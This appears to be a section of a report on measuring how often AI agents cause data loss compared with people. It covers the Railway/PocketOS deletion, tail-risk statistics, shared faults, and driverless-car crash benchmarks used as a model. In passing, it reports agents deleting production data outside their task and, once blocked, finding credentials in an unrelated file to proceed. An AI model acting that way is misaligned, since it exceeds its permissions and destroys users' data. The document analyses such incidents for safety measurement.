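Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the deletion in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Users who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. The old API command that the agent used also made the backups look unavailable. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite, and it has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

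Crane wrote that every Railway token gives its holder full control. Railway's Abdelwahab disputes this and lists narrower kinds that customers could have chosen, but he concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

The agent's guess was wrong regardless of how Railway's system responded, but the system affected how much harm it did. With a narrower token, the command would have failed, and with the 48-hour delay, someone could have reversed the deletion with a click. The infrastructure also distorts any comparison with people. A person who deleted the same volume on the website could have undone it, so harm rates for people using the website and agents using the API would differ even if both made the same errors equally often.

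People do make errors of this kind on Railway. In an older forum thread, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny, who often wiped test volumes, dreaded wiping the production one by accident. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a production volume on 7 May, two weeks after the PocketOS case. The reply was that Railway could restore a deleted volume within 48 hours but could do nothing about a wiped one. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

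Another customer lost a production database when a command run inside it deleted the data but left the storage volume intact. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS had received. According to a reply, Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume, not commands a user runs in a working database. It is unclear from the thread whether a person or an agent ran the command. When the thread closed, the customer was still trying to rebuild the data from the database's logs. These little-known cases may have ended with larger permanent losses than the PocketOS deletion.

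### The same error rate with different losses

Expected loss is the average loss per unit of exposure:

expected loss per task = errors per task × average loss per error

Here are two hypothetical workers, either of whom could be an agent or a person.

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Usual loss per error | $500 | $100 |
| Rare loss | None | $1,000,000, once in 1,000 errors |
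| Average loss per error | $500 | About $1,100 |
| Expected loss per task | $0.50 | $1.10 |

The error rates are equal, but B costs more than twice as much. A trial of 10,000 tasks would probably suggest the opposite, because each worker would make about ten errors, and the chance that B's ten include the million-dollar loss is only 1%. In the other 99% of trials, B appears to cost a fifth as much as A. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rare loss, the tester would need about 3,000 of B's errors, or three million tasks.

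*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates expected loss by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning how far the damage spreads. Recoverability is part of severity, so a good backup lowers the expected loss without changing the agent's behaviour. The probability of a harmful action grows with the number of steps in a session, as the chance of a spreadsheet error grows with the number of formulas. If the probability is one in a million per step, it is about 0.02% for a session of 200 steps and 0.2% for one of 2,000.

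Expected loss still doesn't show whether a firm could survive a single rare error. A firm with $200,000 in the bank can survive two thousand of B's ordinary errors but not one of the rare ones. One remedy is to average only the worst 1% of losses, which gives $500 for A and about $100,000 for B. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) uses a related weighted average in which larger losses count for more. These measures require a good estimate of the distribution of losses, and ten errors don't provide one. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore allows such figures only where the distribution is defensible, and otherwise calls for specific stress scenarios. For PocketOS, a scenario might be the same deletion with no offsite copy.

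### When losses have no stable average

Worker B has only two sizes of loss. Real losses come in every size, and in some fields the large ones follow a power law:

P(loss > x) = x^(−a)

Here x is at least 1 and counts multiples of the smallest loss in the data. The smaller a is, the more common very large losses are. To find the mean, one adds up P(loss > x) over all x. This probability is 1 for every x below 1, so

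mean = 1 + ∫ x^(−a) dx, from 1 to infinity

If a > 1, this equals a/(a − 1). If a ≤ 1, the integral grows without limit, so the mean doesn't exist.

| a | Mean loss | Losses above 1,000 | Data needed to halve the error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 in 1 billion | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 in 32,000 | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 6 | 1 in 4,000 | 64 times |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1 in 2,000 | About 2,000 times |
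| 1 | None | 1 in 1,000 | The average never settles |

For a above 2, the error in the average of n losses shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as in most statistics. For a between 1 and 2, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1 − 1/a). This is very slow when a is close to 1, because much of the mean comes from losses that are usually missing from the sample. With a = 1.2, a quarter of the mean comes from losses above 1,000, but a sample of 100 losses has only about a 2.5% chance of containing one.

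When a is below 1, more data makes the average larger instead of more accurate. The largest of n losses is typically around n^(1/a). With a = 0.7, the largest loss is about 720 in a sample of 100 and about 520,000 in a sample of 10,000. The largest loss alone adds about 7 to the average in the smaller sample and about 52 in the larger one.

Values this low occur in practice. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses in eight lines of business. Six of the eight bank estimates were below 1, but only two by a statistically significant margin. The bank estimates are based on more than 40,000 losses, according to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), which adds that no dataset can prove that its source has an infinite mean. None of these estimates is for deleted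 data, so a could be quite different for deletions by agents or people.

No real loss is infinite, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Chen and Wang accept that the money in the world is finite, but warn that capping the losses can give varying or misleading results. With a = 0.7, the mean is about 208 with a cap of one million and about 835 with a cap of 100 million, so the result depends heavily on the choice of cap.

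Public incident reports would make the estimate worse. If the chance that a loss becomes public rises with the square root of its size, the reported losses follow a power law with a lower by 0.5. True losses with a = 1.5 and a mean of 3 would then look like losses with a = 1 and no mean. (This holds only up to the size at which every loss becomes public.)

Comparing how often losses exceed a stated size, such as $100,000 per incident, is safer because that frequency is defined for any value of a. If an agent and a person work on the same databases with the same backups, the losses that follow their errors may have much the same distribution. The ratio of their error rates is then also the ratio of how often they cause large losses, even if nobody can calculate an average loss. This fails if one of them makes riskier kinds of error, such as deleting whole volumes to fix a login problem.

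### Shared faults and the design effect

This section has so far treated errors as independent, but one version of a model runs in many places at once. If that version tends to make a particular error, the error can recur wherever the same circumstances arise, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol and the HOME variable. People's errors are more varied, since an engineer who misreads a server name at one company has no connection to an engineer who mistypes a path at another.

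Statisticians measure how much such similarity reduces the information in a sample with the design effect. For groups of m sessions each,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

where r is the correlation between sessions in the same group. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative.

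A sample of 10,000 sessions might consist of groups of 100, with each group sharing a codebase and a set of instructions. If r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the sample is equivalent to about 917 independent sessions. The last column applies the rule of three to a record with no severe losses.

| r | Design effect | Worth in independent sessions | Highest error rate compatible with no errors |
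|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 5,025 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 917 | 1 in 300 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 in 33 |

The bounds are approximate, and r can't be estimated from a record with no errors. The formula also applies to the three agents that deleted nothing in the APEX-Agents test. If r is 0.1 between the eight runs of each task, the design effect is 1.7 and the bound is about 1 in 750, between the earlier bounds of 1 in 1,280 and 1 in 160.

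How to group sessions depends on the question. An estimate of one model version's error rate on its present work needn't treat all its sessions as a single group, because the version's tendencies are part of what the rate measures. But for predicting the next version's rate, those sessions together provide only a single data point, however many there are.

Shared faults don't change the expected loss. *R-BED* points out that expected losses add up whether or not the losses are independent, but that dependence affects the rest of the distribution. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a database this year. The expected number of losses is one, whether the losses are independent or share a single cause. If they are independent, ten or more in a year would be extremely unlikely. If a single fault causes them all, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every company loses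 its database at once. Each company's risk is the same in both cases, but with a shared fault an insurer could fail, and so could a hosting company that has to restore 1,000 databases in a day.

Human failures can also share a cause. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion fund. Copies in other regions gave no protection, but a backup with another company saved the data. Railway had a smaller incident in December 2025, which *Incident Report* (Dunnagan and Chen, 2025) traces to a database change by its engineers. It disrupted logins, the website and the API for about eight minutes, although customers' running programs stayed online.

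In these cases, software or central control spread one organisation's error to many users, which doesn't happen when someone mistypes a path at a terminal. But a bad written procedure can lead everyone who follows it to make the same mistake, so r isn't zero for people either. Agents seem likely to have a higher r, though nobody appears to have measured it for both on the same work.

An advantage of shared faults is that one repair can remove them everywhere. Railway's delay now protects every customer who deletes a volume through the API. Suppose an agent runs a million sessions a day, a fault deletes data in 1 of every 100,000, and the vendor fixes it after six weeks, about the time between Sol's release and the Codex patch. The fault would cause about 420 deletions. People who made the same mistake equally often and never learned from one another would cause 3,650 in a year. The agents'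 advantage is smaller if new versions keep introducing new faults, and a repair comes too late if the first occurrence is catastrophic.

### Measuring losses too rare to count

Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate from flight records alone would take three billion hours without such an error. Makers of driverless cars face the same problem when they try to demonstrate safety from miles driven. For agents, three kinds of event that occur more often than severe losses can provide earlier evidence, but each requires an assumption about how it relates to actual losses.

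**Near misses** are errors that a safeguard or a person caught before they did harm. If safeguards fail with probability p, then

expected losses = near misses × p / (1 − p)

If a million sessions produce 500 near misses, the expected number of losses is about five at p = 1% and about 26 at p = 5%. This estimate assumes that p is known and that the errors people catch resemble the ones they miss. It could easily be too low, since obvious errors are easier to catch. Near misses by people are also harder to count, because someone who notices a wrong path before pressing Enter leaves no log entry.

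**Out-of-scope attempts** are actions beyond the agent's authority, whether or not they succeed. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) has a seven-level severity scale for agents that encounter malicious instructions. An agent that tries the forbidden action but lacks the tool for it is at level 1, and one that permanently deletes a file is at level 3. A count of harms alone would leave out the level 1 attempt. Predicting losses from blocked attempts assumes that the agent would have gone ahead if nothing had stopped it. It also assumes that a blocked agent won't find another route, but the PocketOS agent found one in an unrelated file.

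**Precursor events** are the conditions that must coincide for a severe loss to occur. An analyst can estimate the probability of each and multiply them, much as THERP does with the steps of a job. The chain below uses invented numbers for a case like PocketOS.

| Condition | Chance, given the ones above it |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to delete something outside its task | 1 in 1,000 sessions |
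| It has credentials that work on production | 1 in 20 |
| The platform has no undo | 1 in 5 |
| There is no separate backup | 1 in 10 |

The product is one permanent loss per million sessions. Observing 30 such losses would take about 30 million sessions, but observing 30 attempts would take only about 30,000. Auditors can check the other conditions directly by searching for stored tokens and trying to restore backups.

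This method assumes that the list covers every route to the loss and that each probability takes into account the conditions listed above it. Companies that use a platform without an undo may also be careless about backups. If half of them have no separate copy, instead of one in ten, the estimate rises to one loss per 200,000 sessions. Several of GitLab's backups failed together, so treating each safeguard as independent could make the estimate badly wrong.

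A comparison between an engineer and an agent with the same credentials can leave out the last three conditions in the chain, because they are the same for both and only the rates of attempted deletion differ. Railway could use its 48-hour delay to count these attempts, since a customer who undoes a deletion probably didn't want it. But Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the agent's request just like one from a command-line tool or an automated script. Railway would have to start recording who or what sent each command before it could calculate a rate for either.

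## How driverless cars are compared with human drivers

Researchers have been comparing driverless cars with human drivers for more than ten years. They have better data than anyone studying data loss, because cars measure how far they travel and the police record many of the crashes people have. Even so, early results conflicted. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites an analysis of 42 collisions in California that claimed automated cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than people per mile. Eric Teoh and David Kidd found in 2017 that Google's cars crashed 64% less often than people.

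### How many miles it takes

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Their formula extends the rule of three to any level of confidence C. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a fatal failure, the number of failure-free miles needed is

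n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to show that a fleet with some deaths is safer than people. If the fleet's true rate is λ and the human rate is H,

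n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly calling the fleet safer at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates. Detecting a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
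|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with none, to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove a driverless car's safety before its release. Their analysis treated the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, which made the problem easier than it is. The rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, largely because cars had improved.

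The time needed depends on the size of the fleet. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and that widespread use would be the real test. That test is now under way, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026.

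### Building the human benchmark

Researchers at Waymo set out the human side of the comparison in a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective ADS Crash Rate Analysis* (ADS stands for automated driving system). With later refinements, the method works like this:

1. Take police-reported crashes and total miles driven from official records for the areas where Waymo operates.
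2. Keep only passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.
3. Count the vehicles that crashed, not the crashes.
4. Give more weight to the parts of each area where Waymo drives most.
5. Raise the rate of injury crashes to allow for those that people don't report.
6. Calculate a separate rate for each level of severity.

Without the third step, it is easy to compare a driverless fleet with the wrong human crash rate. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that was exactly as safe as human drivers look nearly twice as dangerous.

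For the fifth step, Waymo uses an estimate by NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. If the records contain only 68% of injury crashes, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by 0.68, which is 47% higher. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. The 32% figure is a national average, and the share may differ from city to city.

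Data on Waymo's own crashes come instead from company reports. Since 2021 a federal rule, the Standing General Order, has required companies to report crashes involving their automated cars. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which the car was legally parked, because police databases don't include such vehicles either.

### What Waymo found

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied this approach to Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023). According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the injury crash rate was 80% below the human benchmark, and the police-reported crash rate was 55% below it. Waymo's newest peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It divides crashes into eleven types, and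 the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Waymo publishes updates based on the same methods. The table covers all 271.3 million miles. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals use the Poisson method from the first section, with the human rate treated as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
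|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The correction for unreported crashes accounts for only a small part of the first result, an 82% reduction that would be 74% without it.

The serious injury figure is less certain than its interval implies. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. Results for single cities are even less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but at the human rate, drivers would average only about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, and would have none about 15% of the time.

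Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful test. Figures from a study discussed below suggest that human drivers on similar streets are involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's total distance. Waymo could claim a lower rate with 95% confidence only if it had been involved in no more than one.

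Simulation offers some evidence in the meantime. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused every crash in the sample, so the test couldn't include any new kinds of crash that the software might cause. Testing AI agents only on famous human errors, such as GitLab's, would have the same weakness.

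### An independent count, and a disagreement about San Francisco

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, has done its own comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for unequal reporting, the researchers read companies' descriptions of their crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed those that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. The coders asked whether "a reasonable person" would have told the police about a crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

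The study began with 1,692 records, which described 977 separate incidents. Removing incidents on private land, those with a person driving, those that weren't really crashes and two with missing descriptions left 736. The study classed 159 of these as definitely or possibly worth reporting, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

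Waymo's driverless cars can look much worse or much better than human drivers, depending on which crashes are counted. They had 372 crashes before the coders judged which were reportable, or about 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% more than people. If we count only the 25 that the coders were confident were reportable, Waymo had 88% fewer than people. A similar mismatch may explain part of the claim that automated cars were up to 4,000 times worse, since California required companies to report crashes with any amount of damage.

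The coders' judgments were subjective, but police involvement provides a partial check on them. Company reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes the coders had called reportable, 42% of those they had called possibly reportable and 16% of the rest.

The two research groups disagree most about human drivers' injury crash rates, which both calculated per million miles on streets other than freeways. The middle column below shows the IIHS rates after applying Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

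| City | IIHS human rate | Divided by 0.68 | Waymo's human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for almost the whole difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times the corrected IIHS rate. The most likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive, and dense districts usually have more crashes per mile. The two benchmarks also cover different periods.

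This may be why Waymo's own figures show its largest reduction in injury crashes (90%) in San Francisco, while the IIHS study found only 35% fewer reportable crashes there. Those percentages measure different kinds of crash, so they needn't match. I think Waymo's weighting is fairer, since its cars don't drive evenly across the region. But the choice of which human driving to compare with can affect the result more than correcting for unreported crashes.

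### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims, the claims people make against a driver or company they hold responsible for their losses. Claims data doesn't depend on whether anyone called the police. Someone with a damaged car has a financial reason to claim whether a person or software was driving the other car.

The first study covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. The second study covered 25.3 million miles in four cities and based human claim rates on the zip codes where Waymo operated. In that study, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

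The second study also compared Waymo with people driving the newest cars, which often have automatic braking and similar aids. The reductions were still 86% and 90%. If Waymo's advantage came mainly from its modern vehicles, these figures would have been much smaller.

Liability claims are a narrower measure than crashes. When another driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo car, the claim will usually be against that driver. Nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's latest count (88 of 183) were front-to-rear collisions, and in the IIHS sample Waymo was usually the car in front. A study of liability claims will therefore leave out many of Waymo's crashes, which may help explain why the claims study found a larger reduction in property damage than the 68% in the IIHS study.

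### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's employees wrote the benchmark papers, and the company has an interest in the result. Waymo replies that journals have reviewed the methods and that anyone can download its crash lists and mileage. The IIHS result is stronger support because it comes from a different method. But Teoh and colleagues still had to get the number of driverless miles from Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to report it. An error in that number would make every study that uses it wrong.

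Other companies publish little or no mileage, and a company with a poor record has less reason to volunteer it. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage filed with California regulators to compare driverless cars with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate, while the rate for Cruise, which has since stopped operating driverless cars, was much higher. Waymo's results therefore don't show that driverless cars in general are safer than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead. This requires no mileage, so it can include every company, but it can't show how often any of them crash.

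Another objection is that average drivers are a low standard, since they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog (2026), a site that campaigns for safer streets, called the human bar "way too low" in its headline about the IIHS study. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo itself rejected comparisons with drivers only at their worst and looked for a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver".

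A baseline of sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If impaired or distracted drivers accounted for 10% of the miles and 40% of the injury crashes, for example, the rate for everybody else would be 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds of the average, and Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 73%. Waymo defends comparing its cars with the average because this shows how they change the safety of the streets as they are. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, and add that a lower crash rate than people's doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

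People also help to run the cars. When a Waymo car meets a confusing situation, it can request information from a remote worker. The company says this has always been part of the design and that an outside audit found its practice in line with industry standards. This help does not seem to undermine a comparison of crash rates, because the crashes and miles were recorded for a system that includes those workers. The result would not apply to the same software without them.

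Waymo's system also changes as the miles accumulate. The company combines all its software and hardware versions because dividing the miles would leave too few for a reliable result. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so it drove more than a third of its total in the first half of 2026. The territory grew too, and Waymo's June update, *From the road* (2026), was the first to analyse Atlanta. An average dominated by recent driving is useful for judging the current system, but it could hide a bad software release that ran briefly. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate.

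Empty cars could also make the injury results look better. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside, and a car without a driver always has at least one fewer person who could be hurt. Waymo points out that its injury figures include pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the reduction.

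Some differences could bias the comparison against Waymo. About 41% of its crashes in the IIHS sample happened in the dark, compared with 27% of people's, and driving late at night is generally more dangerous. Neither study could adjust for the time of day because the human mileage records don't include it.

### The RAVE checklist

Scanlon of Waymo and co-authors turned many of these lessons into a checklist called RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), which Waymo says is becoming an international standard. Under RAVE, a study should count the same kinds of crash for driverless cars and human drivers, and measure the miles in which those crashes could have happened. It should also account for geography, road type and the conditions the system was designed for, and explain how it dealt with differences in reporting. Teoh and colleagues followed RAVE's cautious approach to doubtful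 cases by counting them all against the driverless cars.

RAVE also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one driverless system travels 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for human drivers, and another travels 500,000, compared with 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles between crashes, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer. Similarly, if a vendor advertised "10,000 more tasks between deletions", readers couldn't tell how much the deletion rate had fallen.

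Following a checklist doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that adjust for exposure above incident reports and regulatory monitoring as evidence for comparisons, but stresses that their results still depend on how researchers build the benchmark. The San Francisco figures illustrate this dependence.

### What computer work has and lacks

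Computer work has one advantage over driving, because a log can cover every command that people and agents run, whereas police records cover crashes but not the uneventful miles before them. However, computer work mostly lacks agreement on what to record and an obligation to share the records.

In computer work, the closest counterpart to a mile driven is probably a command that deletes or overwrites data. The risk varies for both. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and deleting data from a production database is more dangerous than deleting it from a temporary folder. Researchers could group commands by the kind of data, the permissions and the available backups, measure the human error rate in each group, and weight those rates by the work the agent does. Waymo makes a similar adjustment for where its taxis drive.

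The counterpart to the Standing General Order would be a rule requiring vendors and the companies that use their agents to report every wrong deletion they learn of in a production system, including those they reverse. It should also require them to report the number of deletion commands in each permission mode, since collecting only errors would repeat the gap in the driving data. The IIHS researchers' difficulties suggest that the rule should also require a single current record for each incident and a standard description of the damage. The reporting threshold should change rarely, if at all. The federal rule for driverless cars changed in June 2025, in the middle of Waymo's count (Waymo, 2025), and Teoh and colleagues say the new thresholds are closer to those for police reports.

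Police databases give researchers a record of human drivers' crashes that the car companies don't control. Hosting and backup companies could provide a similar record for computer work if they logged whether each deletion command or restore request came from a person or an agent. Researchers would still need to interview a random sample of users to estimate, separately for people and agents, how many errors these records miss. NHTSA's estimate of unreported crashes likewise draws partly on a telephone survey.

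US police grade injuries on a common scale called KABCO, in which K means killed and A means an incapacitating injury. A scale for data loss could have five grades: restored at once, restored within a day, restored later, partly lost and entirely lost. Assessors would assign the grade 30 days after the error and record separately how important the data was. Grading would still involve judgment, so it would help to have a marker that doesn't, like airbag deployment in a crash. The best candidate may be an emergency restore of a production database from backup, because backup software can log the restore automatically, regardless of whether a person or an agent deleted the data.

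## Choosing the comparator and working one comparison through

Waymo had to decide which human driving to compare its cars with, and anyone comparing an agent with people faces a similar choice. At least five comparators are reasonable. The error rates in the table are invented. Suppose the agent, working alone, makes 4 wrong deletions in 10,000 clean-ups.

| Comparator | Decision it informs | Wrong deletions per 10,000 clean-ups |
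|---|---|---|
| An average worker | Whether losses would fall overall if agents took over work that people of all abilities do now | 20 |
| A competent specialist with the same permissions | Whether to give this job to the agent or to the engineer who does it now | 6 |
| A specialist whose changes a colleague reviews | Whether the agent can replace the team's whole procedure | 1 |
| A person who uses the agent and approves its deletions | Whether to let the agent work alone | 2 |
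| An ordinary script | Whether the job needs any judgement | 0.5 |

This agent is safer than the average worker and the unreviewed specialist, but less safe than everything else in the table. Two people could therefore use accurate figures to make opposite claims about whether agents are safer than people.

For an employer assigning a particular job, the right comparator is usually a specialist in that work. Average workers rarely have administrator rights, so their record is a poor guide to server work. But if the team already requires a second engineer to review every change, an unreviewed specialist is too low a standard.

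People often forget to include a script as a comparator. A script applies the same rule every time, so it's very reliable if the rule is right, but it repeats the error on every run if the rule is wrong. For a repetitive job, the agent could write a script that an engineer reviews once and then runs without the agent.

### When a person approved the command

Suppose an agent asks to delete a directory, the user clicks "approve", and the directory contains a colleague's work. The loss counts toward the agent system's error rate, whoever is to blame, because the approval step is part of that system.

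Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 deletions, 10 of them wrong, and the user rejects six of those 10. The agent's proposals are wrong 1% of the time, the user approves 40% of the wrong ones, and the agent and user together make a wrong deletion 0.4% of the time. Only the 0.4% can be compared with an engineer's error rate on completed deletions, because nobody logs the commands an engineer considers and rejects. If approved errors were attributed only to the user, any agent that always asked for approval would have an error rate of zero.

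What the user approved also matters. If the user typed the exact path, the user made the error and the agent only followed the instruction, but if the user approved "clear out the old builds", the user left the choice of directories to the agent. Who should pay for the loss is a separate question that depends on contracts and the law.

### Whether matching people is enough

The argument for accepting an agent that is only as safe as people is that somebody has to do the work. If the alternative is an engineer who loses data once in 10,000 jobs, rejecting an agent that loses data just as often would not reduce data loss.

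Waiting for a better machine can also do more harm than using an imperfect one. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes a 2017 RAND study in which Kalra and Groves estimated that introducing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The cars would start saving lives sooner, and driving on real roads would help developers improve them.

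People who want a stricter standard for agents usually point to scale, speed, shared faults and missing accountability.

The argument from scale holds when agents do work that nobody would otherwise have done. If a company used to clean up its servers once a month and an agent now does it every day, the same error rate per clean-up produces about thirty times as many losses. The extra clean-ups may still be worthwhile, but the company can't justify their risk by pointing out that people make mistakes too.

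Agents' speed is a weaker reason to demand a lower rate from them. The harm rate already reflects speed, so this would count it twice.

Shared faults matter more to insurers and hosting companies than to a company with one server. Insurers and hosts could reasonably require agents to cause a lower average loss than people, or limit how many customers use the same agent version.

Accountability may make an engineer who fears losing a job more careful, but the engineer's error rate already reflects that care. Accountability also gives the victim compensation and an explanation. A lower error rate doesn't provide these, but a contract could require the vendor to do so.

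Parity with human error rates seems defensible for a job that a person would otherwise do on one company's systems. It is harder to defend for new work, or for a vendor whose faults could affect thousands of customers in a week. Germany's ethics commission on driverless cars made their introduction conditional on being demonstrably safer than human drivers, but did not specify how much safer. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's aim for Sol is no unexpected deletions at all, which is stricter still, but testing cannot show that a rate is zero.

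### How safe the public wants machines to be

Shariff and colleagues ran three preregistered studies with 4,566 people in total. In the first, 1,745 Americans chose the minimum level of safety they would accept in a ride-sharing car. About half considered a self-driving car, and the rest considered a car with a human driver whose safety record was known. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

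The participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. The scale had no option for being worse than average, so the second study asked 896 people to rank themselves among all US drivers. The median answer was the 76th percentile, so about half placed themselves in roughly the safest quarter.

People who thought they were very safe drivers also wanted self-driving cars to be safer. In the first study, people who believed they were more than 50% safer than average had only about a quarter of the odds of accepting a self-driving car that was 50% safer.

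The third study, with 1,925 people, tested whether correcting this overconfidence would make people less demanding. Half of them read that most people overestimate themselves. This group ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They demanded less of human drivers, but not significantly less of self-driving cars. On average, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%, a difference of 11 percentile points. Most of the demand for better-than-average driving therefore applied to human strangers too.

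These answers were about hypothetical rides, and Shariff and colleagues caution that people might behave differently in practice. They collected the answers for the third study in 2018, before driverless taxis were common.

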